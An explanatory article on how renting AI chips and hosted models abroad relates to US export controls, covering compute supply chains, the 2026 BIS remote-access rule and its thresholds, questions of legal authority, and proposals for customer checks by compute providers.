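# Remote access to restricted AI: whether limits on computing power and models can be enforced across borders

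## How renting separates the user of an AI chip from its location

Remote access means using the processing power ("compute") of chips in someone else's data centre over a network, without owning or receiving the chips. Many websites and a good deal of AI run on rented machines. Remote access became a policy issue because governments, especially that of the United States, restrict who may obtain the most advanced AI chips and, since 2026, who may use some AI models. A company that is barred from importing a chip can rent time on the same type of chip in another country. A person in a country where a developer does not offer its model can sometimes reach it through an account that hides their location. In both cases, someone uses a restricted chip or model without anything being shipped across a border. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about how effective the restrictions remain,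 and much of the disagreement depends on how the machines work and who rents them to whom.

### What AI chips do, and why it takes so many

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a recipe for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights. A program gives the model an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and compares the model's guess with the real word. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have improved the guess, adjusts the weights accordingly, and repeats this for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, does not change the weights. The model takes in the user's question and produces the answer piece by piece.

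Nearly all AI computation is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers, and most of the multiplications can be done at the same time. Graphics processors (GPUs) suit this work because their designers built them to compute many pixels at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the present era of AI to around 2010 to 2012, when researchers began training models on GPUs.

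One chip is not enough to train the largest models, because their weights do not fit in its memory and training would take too long. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that writes and enforces export controls, set a threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 arithmetic operations of training, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). Nvidia's H100, a chip often used for comparison, performs at best about 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, one H100 would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to complete a training run of that size. Ten thousand would need just under four months, and longer in practice because the chips spend part of their time waiting for results from other chips.

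Engineers put the chips close together to keep that waiting short. Heim, Fist and colleagues wrote in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that training a large system required chips in one physical place. Inference depends less on having the chips together because each answer is a small job, but a popular service runs many copies of its model at once, so it fills data centres too.

### Renting by the hour and by the year

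According to Heim and colleagues, AI developers often rent chips because few companies can afford such a building, and a large one costs less per chip to run than a small one. A compute provider, a company that sells access to AI chips, supplies power, cooling and a login. The customer sends its code and data over the network, runs the job and downloads the results. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that some uses still require the physical chip, such as autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions. He considers rented access more than sufficient for training a leading model or for most commercial work.

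Customers can rent by the hour with no commitment. From 1 October 2026, the provider Nebius charged $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $9.50 for the newer B300, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Customers who commit to a longer term pay less. In August, a one-year H100 contract cost about $2.80 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, while Nebius charged $3.85 on demand.

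Large customers sign much longer leases. Tan describes Chinese companies that have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. A lease that long, on machines nobody else may use, is close to ownership in every respect except the machines' location. It also gives the provider years to learn who the customer is.

### One rental, party by party

A lease in Sydney shows how many companies can stand between a chip and the person who uses it. The compute provider is Datasection, a Tokyo-listed company that until recently sold data analytics and marketing services. According to Datasection's *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025), the customer pays $297 million a year for three years, plus $74 million to set up a cluster for its exclusive use, and Datasection may extend the lease by two years. The yearly fee works out at about $3.40 per chip-hour for the roughly 10,000 B300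 chips of the first phase. The other parties appear in that notice and in w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026). The last column of the table lists what a company in each position would normally know, which is partly a judgement based on its role.

| Role | In the Sydney lease | What it normally knows about the next party |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Nvidia | Which server maker buys the chips, and often which provider will receive them |
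| Server seller | Inventec, of Taiwan | Who pays for the servers and where they go |
| Data-centre owner | DigiCo, owner of the building | Who its tenant is and how much power the tenant draws |
| Compute provider | Datasection | Who signs the contract and how heavily the chips run |
| Reseller | NowNaw Japan, of Tokyo | Who the customer is and what it has disclosed about its plans |
| Customer | "One of the world's largest cloud service providers" | Which of its staff or account holders use the chips |
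| End user | Not public | |

Datasection has never named the customer in public, citing confidentiality. The *Financial Times* reported that it is Tencent, the Chinese technology group, and w.media reports that Datasection has neither confirmed nor denied this. Datasection appears to know whose work its machines will do, but an outsider reading its accounts finds NowNaw, the intermediary in a three-year contract worth $891 million. NowNaw has share capital of 10 million yen, about $64,000. One person owns 90% of it, and Datasection's notices of December 2025 and August 2026 give different names for that person. None of this is evidence of wrongdoing, but a check on the customer that stopped at the name on the contract would find a very small Japanese firm.

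The chain can be longer. For an earlier order, Datasection did not own the machines, according to its *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (2026). They belonged to an overseas company that it also declined to name. Datasection bought the capacity through a firm that NowNaw had set up and sold it to the customer through NowNaw, at about $33 million a month in early 2026. Datasection has since ended that contract. In the same notice, it reported that full operation in Sydney would start later than planned.

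By January 2025, one BIS programme for approving data centres allowed for separate companies to own the building, guard it, own the machines, control the logins and use the compute, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

Companies vary in how far down the supply chain they look. *Segment Information*, a part of Nvidia's annual report, separates direct customers, such as distributors and server makers, from the indirect customers who buy through them. Nvidia clears every cloud partner before the partner receives its products, whether directly or through a server maker, a spokesperson said in Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. The tenants who rent from that partner are one step further down the chain. Server makers keep their own records but may not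 share them. When a rack of restricted Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai, reporters gave its serial number to the manufacturer, Gigabyte, which declined to say who had bought it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

In a smaller deal in Jakarta, each company again answered for its own part. The chips went from Nvidia to the server builder Aivres and then to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, which rented them to INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai. Indosat paid about $100 million for 32 racks of 72 chips, 2,304 in all. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Nvidia said it had vetted its partners, Indosat's chief executive said every foreign customer goes through the same regulation, and INF Tech said it does no military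 research. Representatives of Fudan University, where INF Tech's founder heads the AI institute, reportedly sat in on the negotiations, though only INF Tech signed, so a contract that names the customer correctly may still leave out others with an interest in the machines.

Both deals had a customer lined up before the hardware was bought. Aivres reportedly found INF Tech before Indosat bought anything, and Datasection signed its Sydney customer in October 2025, two months before it ordered the servers from Inventec. The sellers could have asked who would use the hardware before they shipped it, and someone in the supply chain could have told them. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips without a customer in mind.

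Lenders can also require chip providers to monitor their customers. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used a Singapore subsidiary to rent 2,304 chips in Norway from the British company Nscale. The subsidiary's name became public only because Nscale had to publish a loan agreement when it prepared to sell shares in the United States. The lender, Macquarie, had required Nscale to monitor how the subsidiary used the chips and to report "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations", according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*.

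Nscale could probably see only part of what a customer did with its chips. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider's billing records and basic hardware data are probably enough to tell training from inference and to estimate how much compute a job used. This information does not show what data the customer trained on or what the model is for. To learn that, the provider would need to look at the customer's code and data, which confidential computing can prevent by keeping data encrypted even while the chip works on it.

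### The chip, the use of the chip, and the model

A government that wants to limit what others do with AI can regulate one of three things, but a rule on one leaves gaps that rules on the other two might fill.

An AI chip has a serial number and a delivery address, and a full rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Sastry and colleagues call hardware excludable, meaning that a seller can keep it from someone, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, which people can copy at almost no cost.

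Renting out a chip is a service, and for years BIS treated it as outside export control. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's old reasoning that a company supplying computing capacity ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 departs from that position, chiefly by requiring licences for chips bound for foreign data centres that supply large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers access through an intermediary, so leasing through a firm in NowNaw's position does not exempt the lease.

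Someone who only wants answers from a finished model rents no chips, so limits on chips and their rental do not affect them. A separate kind of rule covers the model itself. The January 2025 rule that Wiley Rein describes would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models anywhere in the world, though BIS never enforced it. A rule on models does not stop a company from training its own.

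How well a rule on models can be enforced depends on where the weights are. A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner. Users send requests through an account and get back answers but never the weights, and the developer can refuse service or close the account at any time. A model with open weights is a file that anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Its developer has no account to close and usually doesn't know who is running it. But a large model needs many chips to run, so a rule on hardware might still matter after the weights are published.

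### What a connection reveals

People who rent chips or use a hosted model connect over the internet, and the first thing the provider learns about them is a network address. This is a number that identifies the connection a message came from, and every message includes it so that the provider can reply. Internet companies hold these numbers in blocks, and commercial databases match the blocks to places, so a provider can usually guess a user's country and, less reliably, their town.

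An IP address belongs to a connection rather than a person, so an engineer from a Beijing company who works in Singapore has a Singaporean address, and an American tourist in Shanghai has a Chinese one. The remote-access rule depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, which even an undisguised address does not show.

Encryption in transit scrambles a message while it travels between the user's machine and the server. The telecoms companies that carry the message can't read it, but they can still record which two addresses are communicating, when, and how much data passes between them. The server unscrambles the message, so this encryption doesn't hide it from the company that runs the hosted model.

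An anonymising network sends the user's traffic through a relay, so the website receives the relay's address instead of the user's. With a virtual private network (VPN), one operator runs the relay and knows both the user's address and the website he visits. Tor uses several relays so that no single operator knows both. Tan lists VPNs, along with anonymous shell companies, among the things that would make it hard for a provider to tell restricted customers from others. An anonymising network hides an address but not a signature, a bank transfer or a three-year lease, so it probably makes far more difference for a cheap personal account on a hosted model than for a rental of 10,000 chips in Sydney, where a shell company would matter more.

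Legitimate users also depend on internet addresses, encryption and relays. Computers need addresses to receive replies, and companies use them to spot break-ins. Encryption protects bank payments, medical records and the trade secrets a firm sends to a rented machine. Employers have staff connect through VPNs from home or hotels, and journalists and dissidents use Tor to get past censors. A provider therefore learns very little about a customer from finding that they use a relay.

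When a chip crosses a border, an exporter ships it, a carrier moves it and a recipient signs for it, and a rule can apply to any of them. Renting lets a customer use a chip without possessing it, which makes it less clear which party a rule can bind. The customer in the Sydney lease, if it is Tencent, has its headquarters in China, deals with an agent in Japan and uses machines in Australia that contain an American company's chips. Governments can sometimes influence one of these parties without a rule. In November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Oracle had cancelled a lease of about 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns. Reuters relayed the report in *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026) but could not verify it. Oracle, however, is an American company, unlike Datasection and NowNaw.

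## What US law restricts, from the 2022 chip controls to the 2026 remote-access rule

For about four years, US export law restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies but, as law firms generally read it, left those companies free to rent the same chips abroad. The restrictions are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS applies through the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations list controlled items and specify the countries, buyers and uses for which a seller needs a licence. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), the act authorises control of the export, re-export and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. A rental normally transfers none of these to the customer.

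The regulations apply outside the United States. They cover advanced chips made abroad with US technology, even after a foreign company builds them into servers, as National Law Review explains. A Taiwanese manufacturer that sells servers to a Japanese company in Australia may therefore need a US licence.

### Controls on sales, 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them, chipmaking equipment and certain supercomputer projects, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). One criterion was the speed of a chip's links to other chips, and Nvidia responded by designing versions for China with slower links. In October 2023 BIS replaced that criterion with "performance density", roughly a chip's processing power for its size. It also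 extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to stop shipments through third countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes.

The same revision added a control based on the buyer's headquarters rather than the chip's destination. From 17 November 2023, section 744.23(a)(3) of the regulations required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company that meets this test is called a "covered company" below. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore could no longer buy H100s there without a licence, but BIS did not specify whether the subsidiary could rent them.

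Most companies relied on BIS's older advice, which suggested that it could. BIS gave that advice in a January 2009 opinion on grid and cloud computing and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly reasoned that a foreigner who used software on an American server without downloading anything had not received an export.

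In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on emergency powers against malicious cyber activity, not export law. The department had not finalized it when the administration changed a year later.

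A week before that change, BIS published a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, but exempted companies in 18 allied and partner countries and capped what many others could receive. Mondaq reports that a buyer could also receive a small amount each year without a licence. The rule also controlled the weights of unpublished models through a new export classification, 4E091, which could extend to models that foreign companies trained abroad in data centres with controlled chips, according to Wiley Rein.

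Most of the rule's requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce them. According to Baker McKenzie, BIS also warned in 2025 that giving companies in China access to advanced chips to train AI models could require a licence if the work might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial rentals of these chips seem to have remained outside the controls.

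### A bill, a sale and a clarification

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to what BIS may control. According to Baker McKenzie, the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would not restrict anything until BIS wrote regulations specifying the items, countries and users.

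An earlier version, introduced in September 2024, had lapsed in the Senate. In July 2026 Freshfields thought the new one had a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill, but WilmerHale wrote in mid-November that it had not yet done so. If the Senate does not pass it before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

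The day after the House vote, BIS announced that it would consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to buyers in China itself. Applicants must show that the sales will not reduce supply to American customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive. The rule in the Federal Register also requires the recipient to check its own customers "to screen and prevent unauthorized remote access". BIS had in mind rentals inside China, where a blacklisted organisation might log in to chips that BIS had approved for someone else.

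In May 2026 BIS confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence to buy the most powerful chips, even if the company itself is in Singapore or Sydney (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). The requirement dates from 2023, but the Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different section of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026). When BIS stopped enforcing that rule, companies asked whether the requirement still applied. The guidance covered buying chips abroad, and BIS addressed renting them six months later.

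### What the remote-access rule requires

BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 19 November 2026. The rule took effect that day, and the public may comment until mid-January 2027. BIS announced it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), where "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes that unusual phrase as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the military balance among BIS's stated concerns.

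The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the regulations, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip, or a server containing one, if the person doing so has "knowledge" that the item is going to a data centre that provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing power to or for covered companies. It does not ban rentals. The requirement applies in every foreign country, including close allies, and BIS decides applications case by case.

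The word "for" extends the requirement to companies that are not covered themselves. In the preamble, which explains the rule, BIS gives the example of a customer from an unrestricted country that uses the chips to train models for a covered company or provide models to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that data centres may have to learn about their customers' customers and rewrite their contracts to do so. A Singaporean start-up that rents chips in Johor and sells a chatbot service to a bank in Shanghai could fit BIS's description if the amount of compute is large enough.

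### The threshold in hardware

BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832 (989.5 × 16). Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. A data centre with 757 H100s has an aggregate TPP of 11,984,824, which is under the limit, and one with 758 has 12,000,656, which is over it. The figures below are from National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), which made the conversion because BIS had not.

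| Hardware | Approximate TPP of one unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold, equivalent to 758 H100s, is small by the standards of large AI companies. At peak speed, that many H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The first phase of Datasection's cluster in Sydney, with about 10,000 B300s, is 45 times the threshold. The 2,304 B200s that ByteDance rented in Norway are about seven times the threshold, as are the 2,304 chips that INF Tech rented in Jakarta, if they are B200s. If BIS is willing to refuse licences, such deals will be hard to repeat without its consent.

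A mid-sized start-up could afford to rent enough chips to reach the threshold. At the August 2026 price for a one-year contract, about $2.80 per chip per hour, 758 H100s cost $18.6 million a year. At the rate in the Sydney lease, 223 B300s cost about $6.6 million. Because the threshold is fixed, a customer needs fewer chips, and probably less money, to reach it with each new generation.

The Diffusion Rule exempted small buyers up to 26,900,000 TPP, more than twice the new threshold, but that limit applied to what one recipient could import in a year. The new threshold applies to the computing power available to covered companies, regardless of when the data centre bought the chips. TPP measures the rate at which chips can compute, and the law firms' accounts of the rule mention no minimum duration. On a literal reading, a customer with access to 758 H100s for one afternoon would exceed the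 limit, while a customer with access to 757 for five years would not.

A provider cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing the chips among several buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. These are sites whose networks let them share work and data as a single whole, even if they are not physically close. It is less clear which customers a provider should add together. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building, each has access to 6.3 million TPP and the pair to 12.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds no clear answer in the rule on whether the pair would trigger the licence requirement. The answer could decide whether a provider with dozens of small Chinese customers needs a licence.

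### What a seller must find out

In the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot escape the requirement by avoiding the facts. A note to section 744.24 adds that, to show it lacked knowledge, an exporter must obtain information about the foreign data centre's own customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in China or another listed country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. According to National Law Review, BIS added the ownership test to stop companies from avoiding the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary.

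If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a restricted use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. Usually, a company that has no information about its customer's customers is not presumed to know what they are doing. In an arrangement like the one in Sydney, a server maker in Inventec's position would need to see Datasection's records of who is behind NowNaw Japan. Datasection may keep its customer's name from the public, but a supplier that was also refused the name would have good reason not to ship.

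The law firms that advise on the rule already describe its scope differently. Most say the licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also includes companies that people in China own or control, which is closer to the wording of the note on customer checks. The difference would matter for a company headquartered in Singapore whose Chinese founder holds most of the shares. BIS can settle individual cases by telling a company in writing that it needs a licence for particular items.

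BIS also removed an exemption that foreign server makers might have used. A foreign product with only a small share of American content normally falls outside the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that re-exporters cannot rely on this exemption if they know of a restricted use anywhere in the supply chain.

### Chips already installed

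A data centre may buy chips for local customers and later find a Chinese tenant. BIS treats this change from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips do not move or change owners. If a Norwegian provider bought 2,000 B200s for Norwegian customers and then leased 334 of them to a covered company, it would need BIS's permission for the lease, even if someone else had imported the chips. Sellers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

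Data centres that already served covered companies before the rule appeared have 90 days to get a licence to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and notes that providers must have the licence by then; an application alone is not enough. The provision applies to anyone who supplies a "significant volume of compute power". BIS does not define the phrase, but it probably means the same 12,000,000 TPP. A provider that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions". That is an odd sanction for conduct that needs a licence, and it reads more like a warning that the provider will get no more American chips.

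### The recommender exception and the five countries

The new control has one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, such as the next video in a social media feed. The data centre must provide the compute exclusively for such a system, and the exporter must file a report with BIS. The exception does not cover systems that generate new content. ByteDance could perhaps use it for chips that only choose which TikTok videos to show, but not for chips that also run a chatbot. BIS would need a way to tell those uses apart, which the report alone does not provide.

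A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS also threatens import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

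Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need this country licence, provided the supplier reports each month what it shipped, how much and to whom. They still need a licence under section 744.24 if they rent too much compute to covered companies. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore equip a data centre more easily than a Malaysian competitor can, but it is no freer to take a large Chinese tenant.

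The United Arab Emirates gets different treatment. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists it among the destinations that now need a licence, with an exception for deals involving only companies the US government has approved in advance. In July 2026 BIS had cleared the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence.

### What the rule leaves out

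The rule's largest omission is computing power located in the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a chip in a Virginia data centre has been through none of these. National Law Review concludes that the rule does not by its terms cover compute rented from a facility in the United States. A Chinese company that needs a licence to rent 758 H100s in Malaysia would not need one under this rule to rent ten thousand in Virginia. Other laws might still stop it, including sanctions and the controls on support for military intelligence and weapons programmes. The government can also question or pressure American providers more easily.

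Oddly, a rule meant to make the chip's location matter less still depends heavily on it. The customer checks that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have covered data centres in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act might cover them too, because its definition requires a foreign person to use an item from a distance but doesn't require the item to be abroad.

BIS also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including classification 4E091, so the regulations no longer list model weights as a controlled item in their own right. Morrison Foerster and others describe the repeal as part of a broader removal of rules that BIS had already stopped enforcing. Export controls can still apply to models. Supplying models to covered companies can count towards the threshold when the models run in a foreign data centre, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department had used export controls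 to make Anthropic withdraw two hosted models for almost three weeks. But section 744.24 does not apply to publishing model weights or serving a model from American data centres.

### Whether BIS has the authority

Critics of the rule can argue that Congress gave BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of items, and that renting out computing power is a service. BIS took that view in 2009 and 2014. WilmerHale points out that BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed a new statute. When the House passed that bill in January 2026, it too seems to have assumed that the 2018 act did not already let BIS control remote access.

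BIS can reply that the new control is on hardware. Under export law, whether a seller needs a licence has long depended on what the buyer will do with the item. For example, a seller of ordinary laboratory equipment may need one if it knows the equipment will help build a weapon. On this view, renting to a covered company is another use BIS may ask about before a chip leaves the seller. Greenberg Traurig reports that BIS describes the rule as a logical extension of its existing chip controls.

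The reply seems persuasive for new shipments, because a seller exports a physical chip and BIS sets the conditions. It is less persuasive for chips already abroad. The regulations define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use, but treating a new tenant as such a change gives BIS a say in foreign companies' rental contracts for as long as the chips last.

The reply is weakest for a service that began before the rule and continues after it, because nobody exports anything and the use does not change. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. If a court rejected part of the rule, it would most likely be the part covering these services, but BIS could still refuse providers their next shipment of chips.

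A court may not be able to rule on this soon, because the 2018 act exempts BIS from much of the ordinary law under which companies challenge federal agencies. A company might have to wait until BIS penalised it and then raise the argument in its defence. Congress could end the dispute over future rentals by passing the bill.

### Whether the rentals were already illegal

BIS also argues in the preamble that the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in China already covered some rentals, and that this control "has never been limited" to chips delivered to Chinese companies. As Holland & Knight quote it, BIS reads the control as applying when a covered company is the direct or indirect purchaser, or when it is the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre, with more than 50 percent of the total compute. BIS advises companies that have violated this requirement to report themselves.

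Read this way, the older control covers different deals from the new one. Suppose a Chinese company rents 3,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a data centre. It has 30 percent of the compute, so the older control does not apply, but its 47 million TPP is far above the new threshold. Another Chinese company rents all 500 H100s in a small data centre. Its 7.9 million TPP is below the new threshold, but the company is the exclusive user, and the older control, as law firms describe it, has no minimum amount. A provider that checks only the new threshold of 12 million TPP could therefore still break the law as BIS understands it.

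The word "for" partly supports BIS's reading. If a company fills a data centre with chips because one Chinese tenant has signed a long lease for all of them, then in ordinary English it has bought the chips for that tenant. The Sydney lease seems to fit that description. If the customer there is Tencent, the servers would have needed a licence under BIS's reading even before November 2026.

The history weakens BIS's claim that the ban had existed all along, though. A National Law Review article notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly include computing services, and it mocks the idea of a ban that nobody had noticed. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". The 50 percent test comes from the 2026 preamble, so a provider trying to comply in 2024 could hardly have guessed the figure. As late as May 2026, BIS's guidance opened by describing the requirement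 as covering exports *to* companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. In July, Freshfields still told clients that US export controls did not generally prohibit such rentals.

Companies can also point to the doubts about which parts of the Diffusion Rule survived. For about a year after May 2025, exporters were unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied even to outright sales, and BIS published guidance because they had asked. It would be hard to show that a provider in that period knew the requirement applied to rentals. BIS's reading might still be correct, but knowledge and good faith affect how severely BIS punishes a violation.

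Two penalties from 2026 suggest how much self-reporting can reduce a fine, although neither involved rented chips. Applied Materials paid $252 million for illegal exports to China, twice the value of the goods and the most the statute allows. Bosch, which had reported its own shipments to Huawei, paid BIS about $36 million, half the value of its goods. If a provider or server maker with a large Chinese tenant from 2024 reports itself now, it accepts a reading of the law that its lawyers might defeat. But if it stays silent and BIS turns out to be right, those two cases suggest it could pay four times as much.

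## The view that rented computing is easier to control than chips

The remote-access rule treats rented chips as a gap in the controls on sales. Some of the researchers who described that gap in 2023 thought renting also gave governments an advantage. A company that owns a chip can use it as it likes for as long as the chip works, whereas a provider that rents out the same chip measures the customer's use and can cut it off. These researchers wanted AI developers to keep renting, but from providers that knew who the developers were.

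### Four properties of compute

Much of the case rests on a more general argument by Sastry and colleagues about which ingredient of AI a government can realistically regulate. They compared compute with data, algorithms, skilled people and finished models on four properties, and rated only compute high on all four.

Compute is *detectable* because a large cluster is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 H100s. A server with eight of those chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole machine needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The building needs permits and a large grid connection, and sometimes costs billions of dollars. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023, though the number has presumably grown since.

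Compute is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can unplug it. A published method is harder to withhold, as the US government found when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute is also *quantifiable* because anyone can count chips and look up their speed, whereas measures of talent such as citation counts are crude and favour older researchers.

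Finally, *supply is concentrated*. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, and a few large companies dominated the business of renting out computing power.

Sastry and colleagues caution that a satellite photograph can reveal a data centre but not what runs inside it. To learn that, a government needs the owner to monitor and report, which raises privacy problems. They also accept that large data centres would be less useful as a point of control if developers learned to train models across many scattered sites.

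Excludability matters most in the choice between selling and renting, because whoever has the chip controls who can use it. A provider keeps that control when it rents out a chip, but a seller passes it to the buyer.

### Taking back a rented chip

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) bases its proposal on the difference between exporting chips and renting out computing power. Egan and Heim argue that nobody can recall an exported chip or control what it does, and that a buyer can combine many small purchases into one powerful cluster. Renting gives the customer only "point-in-time compute power". The provider knows how much each customer uses because it bills for that use, and it can reduce or end the service at any time. A government could therefore restrict only the largest users and change the limit as the risks change.

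Later cases mostly fit the argument. If the *Financial Times* is right, concerns raised by US officials were enough to end Tencent's lease from Oracle. By contrast, reporters could not find out who had bought the restricted rack that turned up in Shanghai.

The power to cut off a customer belongs to the provider, however, so a government has to persuade or compel the provider to use it. Cutting off a customer also prevents only future use. A customer that has finished training a model can download the weights and keep them after the account closes.

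Egan and Heim opposed banning Chinese companies from renting computing power, as a bill of July 2023 would have done. They argued that American providers would lose business while China built its own capacity or rented elsewhere. They proposed requiring a licence for large rentals only if the customer was on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations subject to special licence requirements. For everyone else, the government would first find out who was renting and how much.

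### How the customer checks would work

The scheme borrows from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to verify their clients' identities. The government would first set a threshold in total arithmetic operations, at about the number used to train the leading models of the time. Egan and Heim give the example of GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. A provider can calculate a customer's total by multiplying the hours billed by the speed of the chips.

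The provider would keep a running total and might set alerts for when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached 100% without having passed the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few customers to reach the threshold unexpectedly, because an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team. They also expected most customers to be far below or far above the threshold.

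A large customer would then have to prove its identity by supplying its registration papers, tax number and directors' names, along with the birth date, nationality and home address of each "beneficial owner". Under the American definition the proposal uses, this is a person who has substantial control of a company or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would check the answers against government registers, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet it to.

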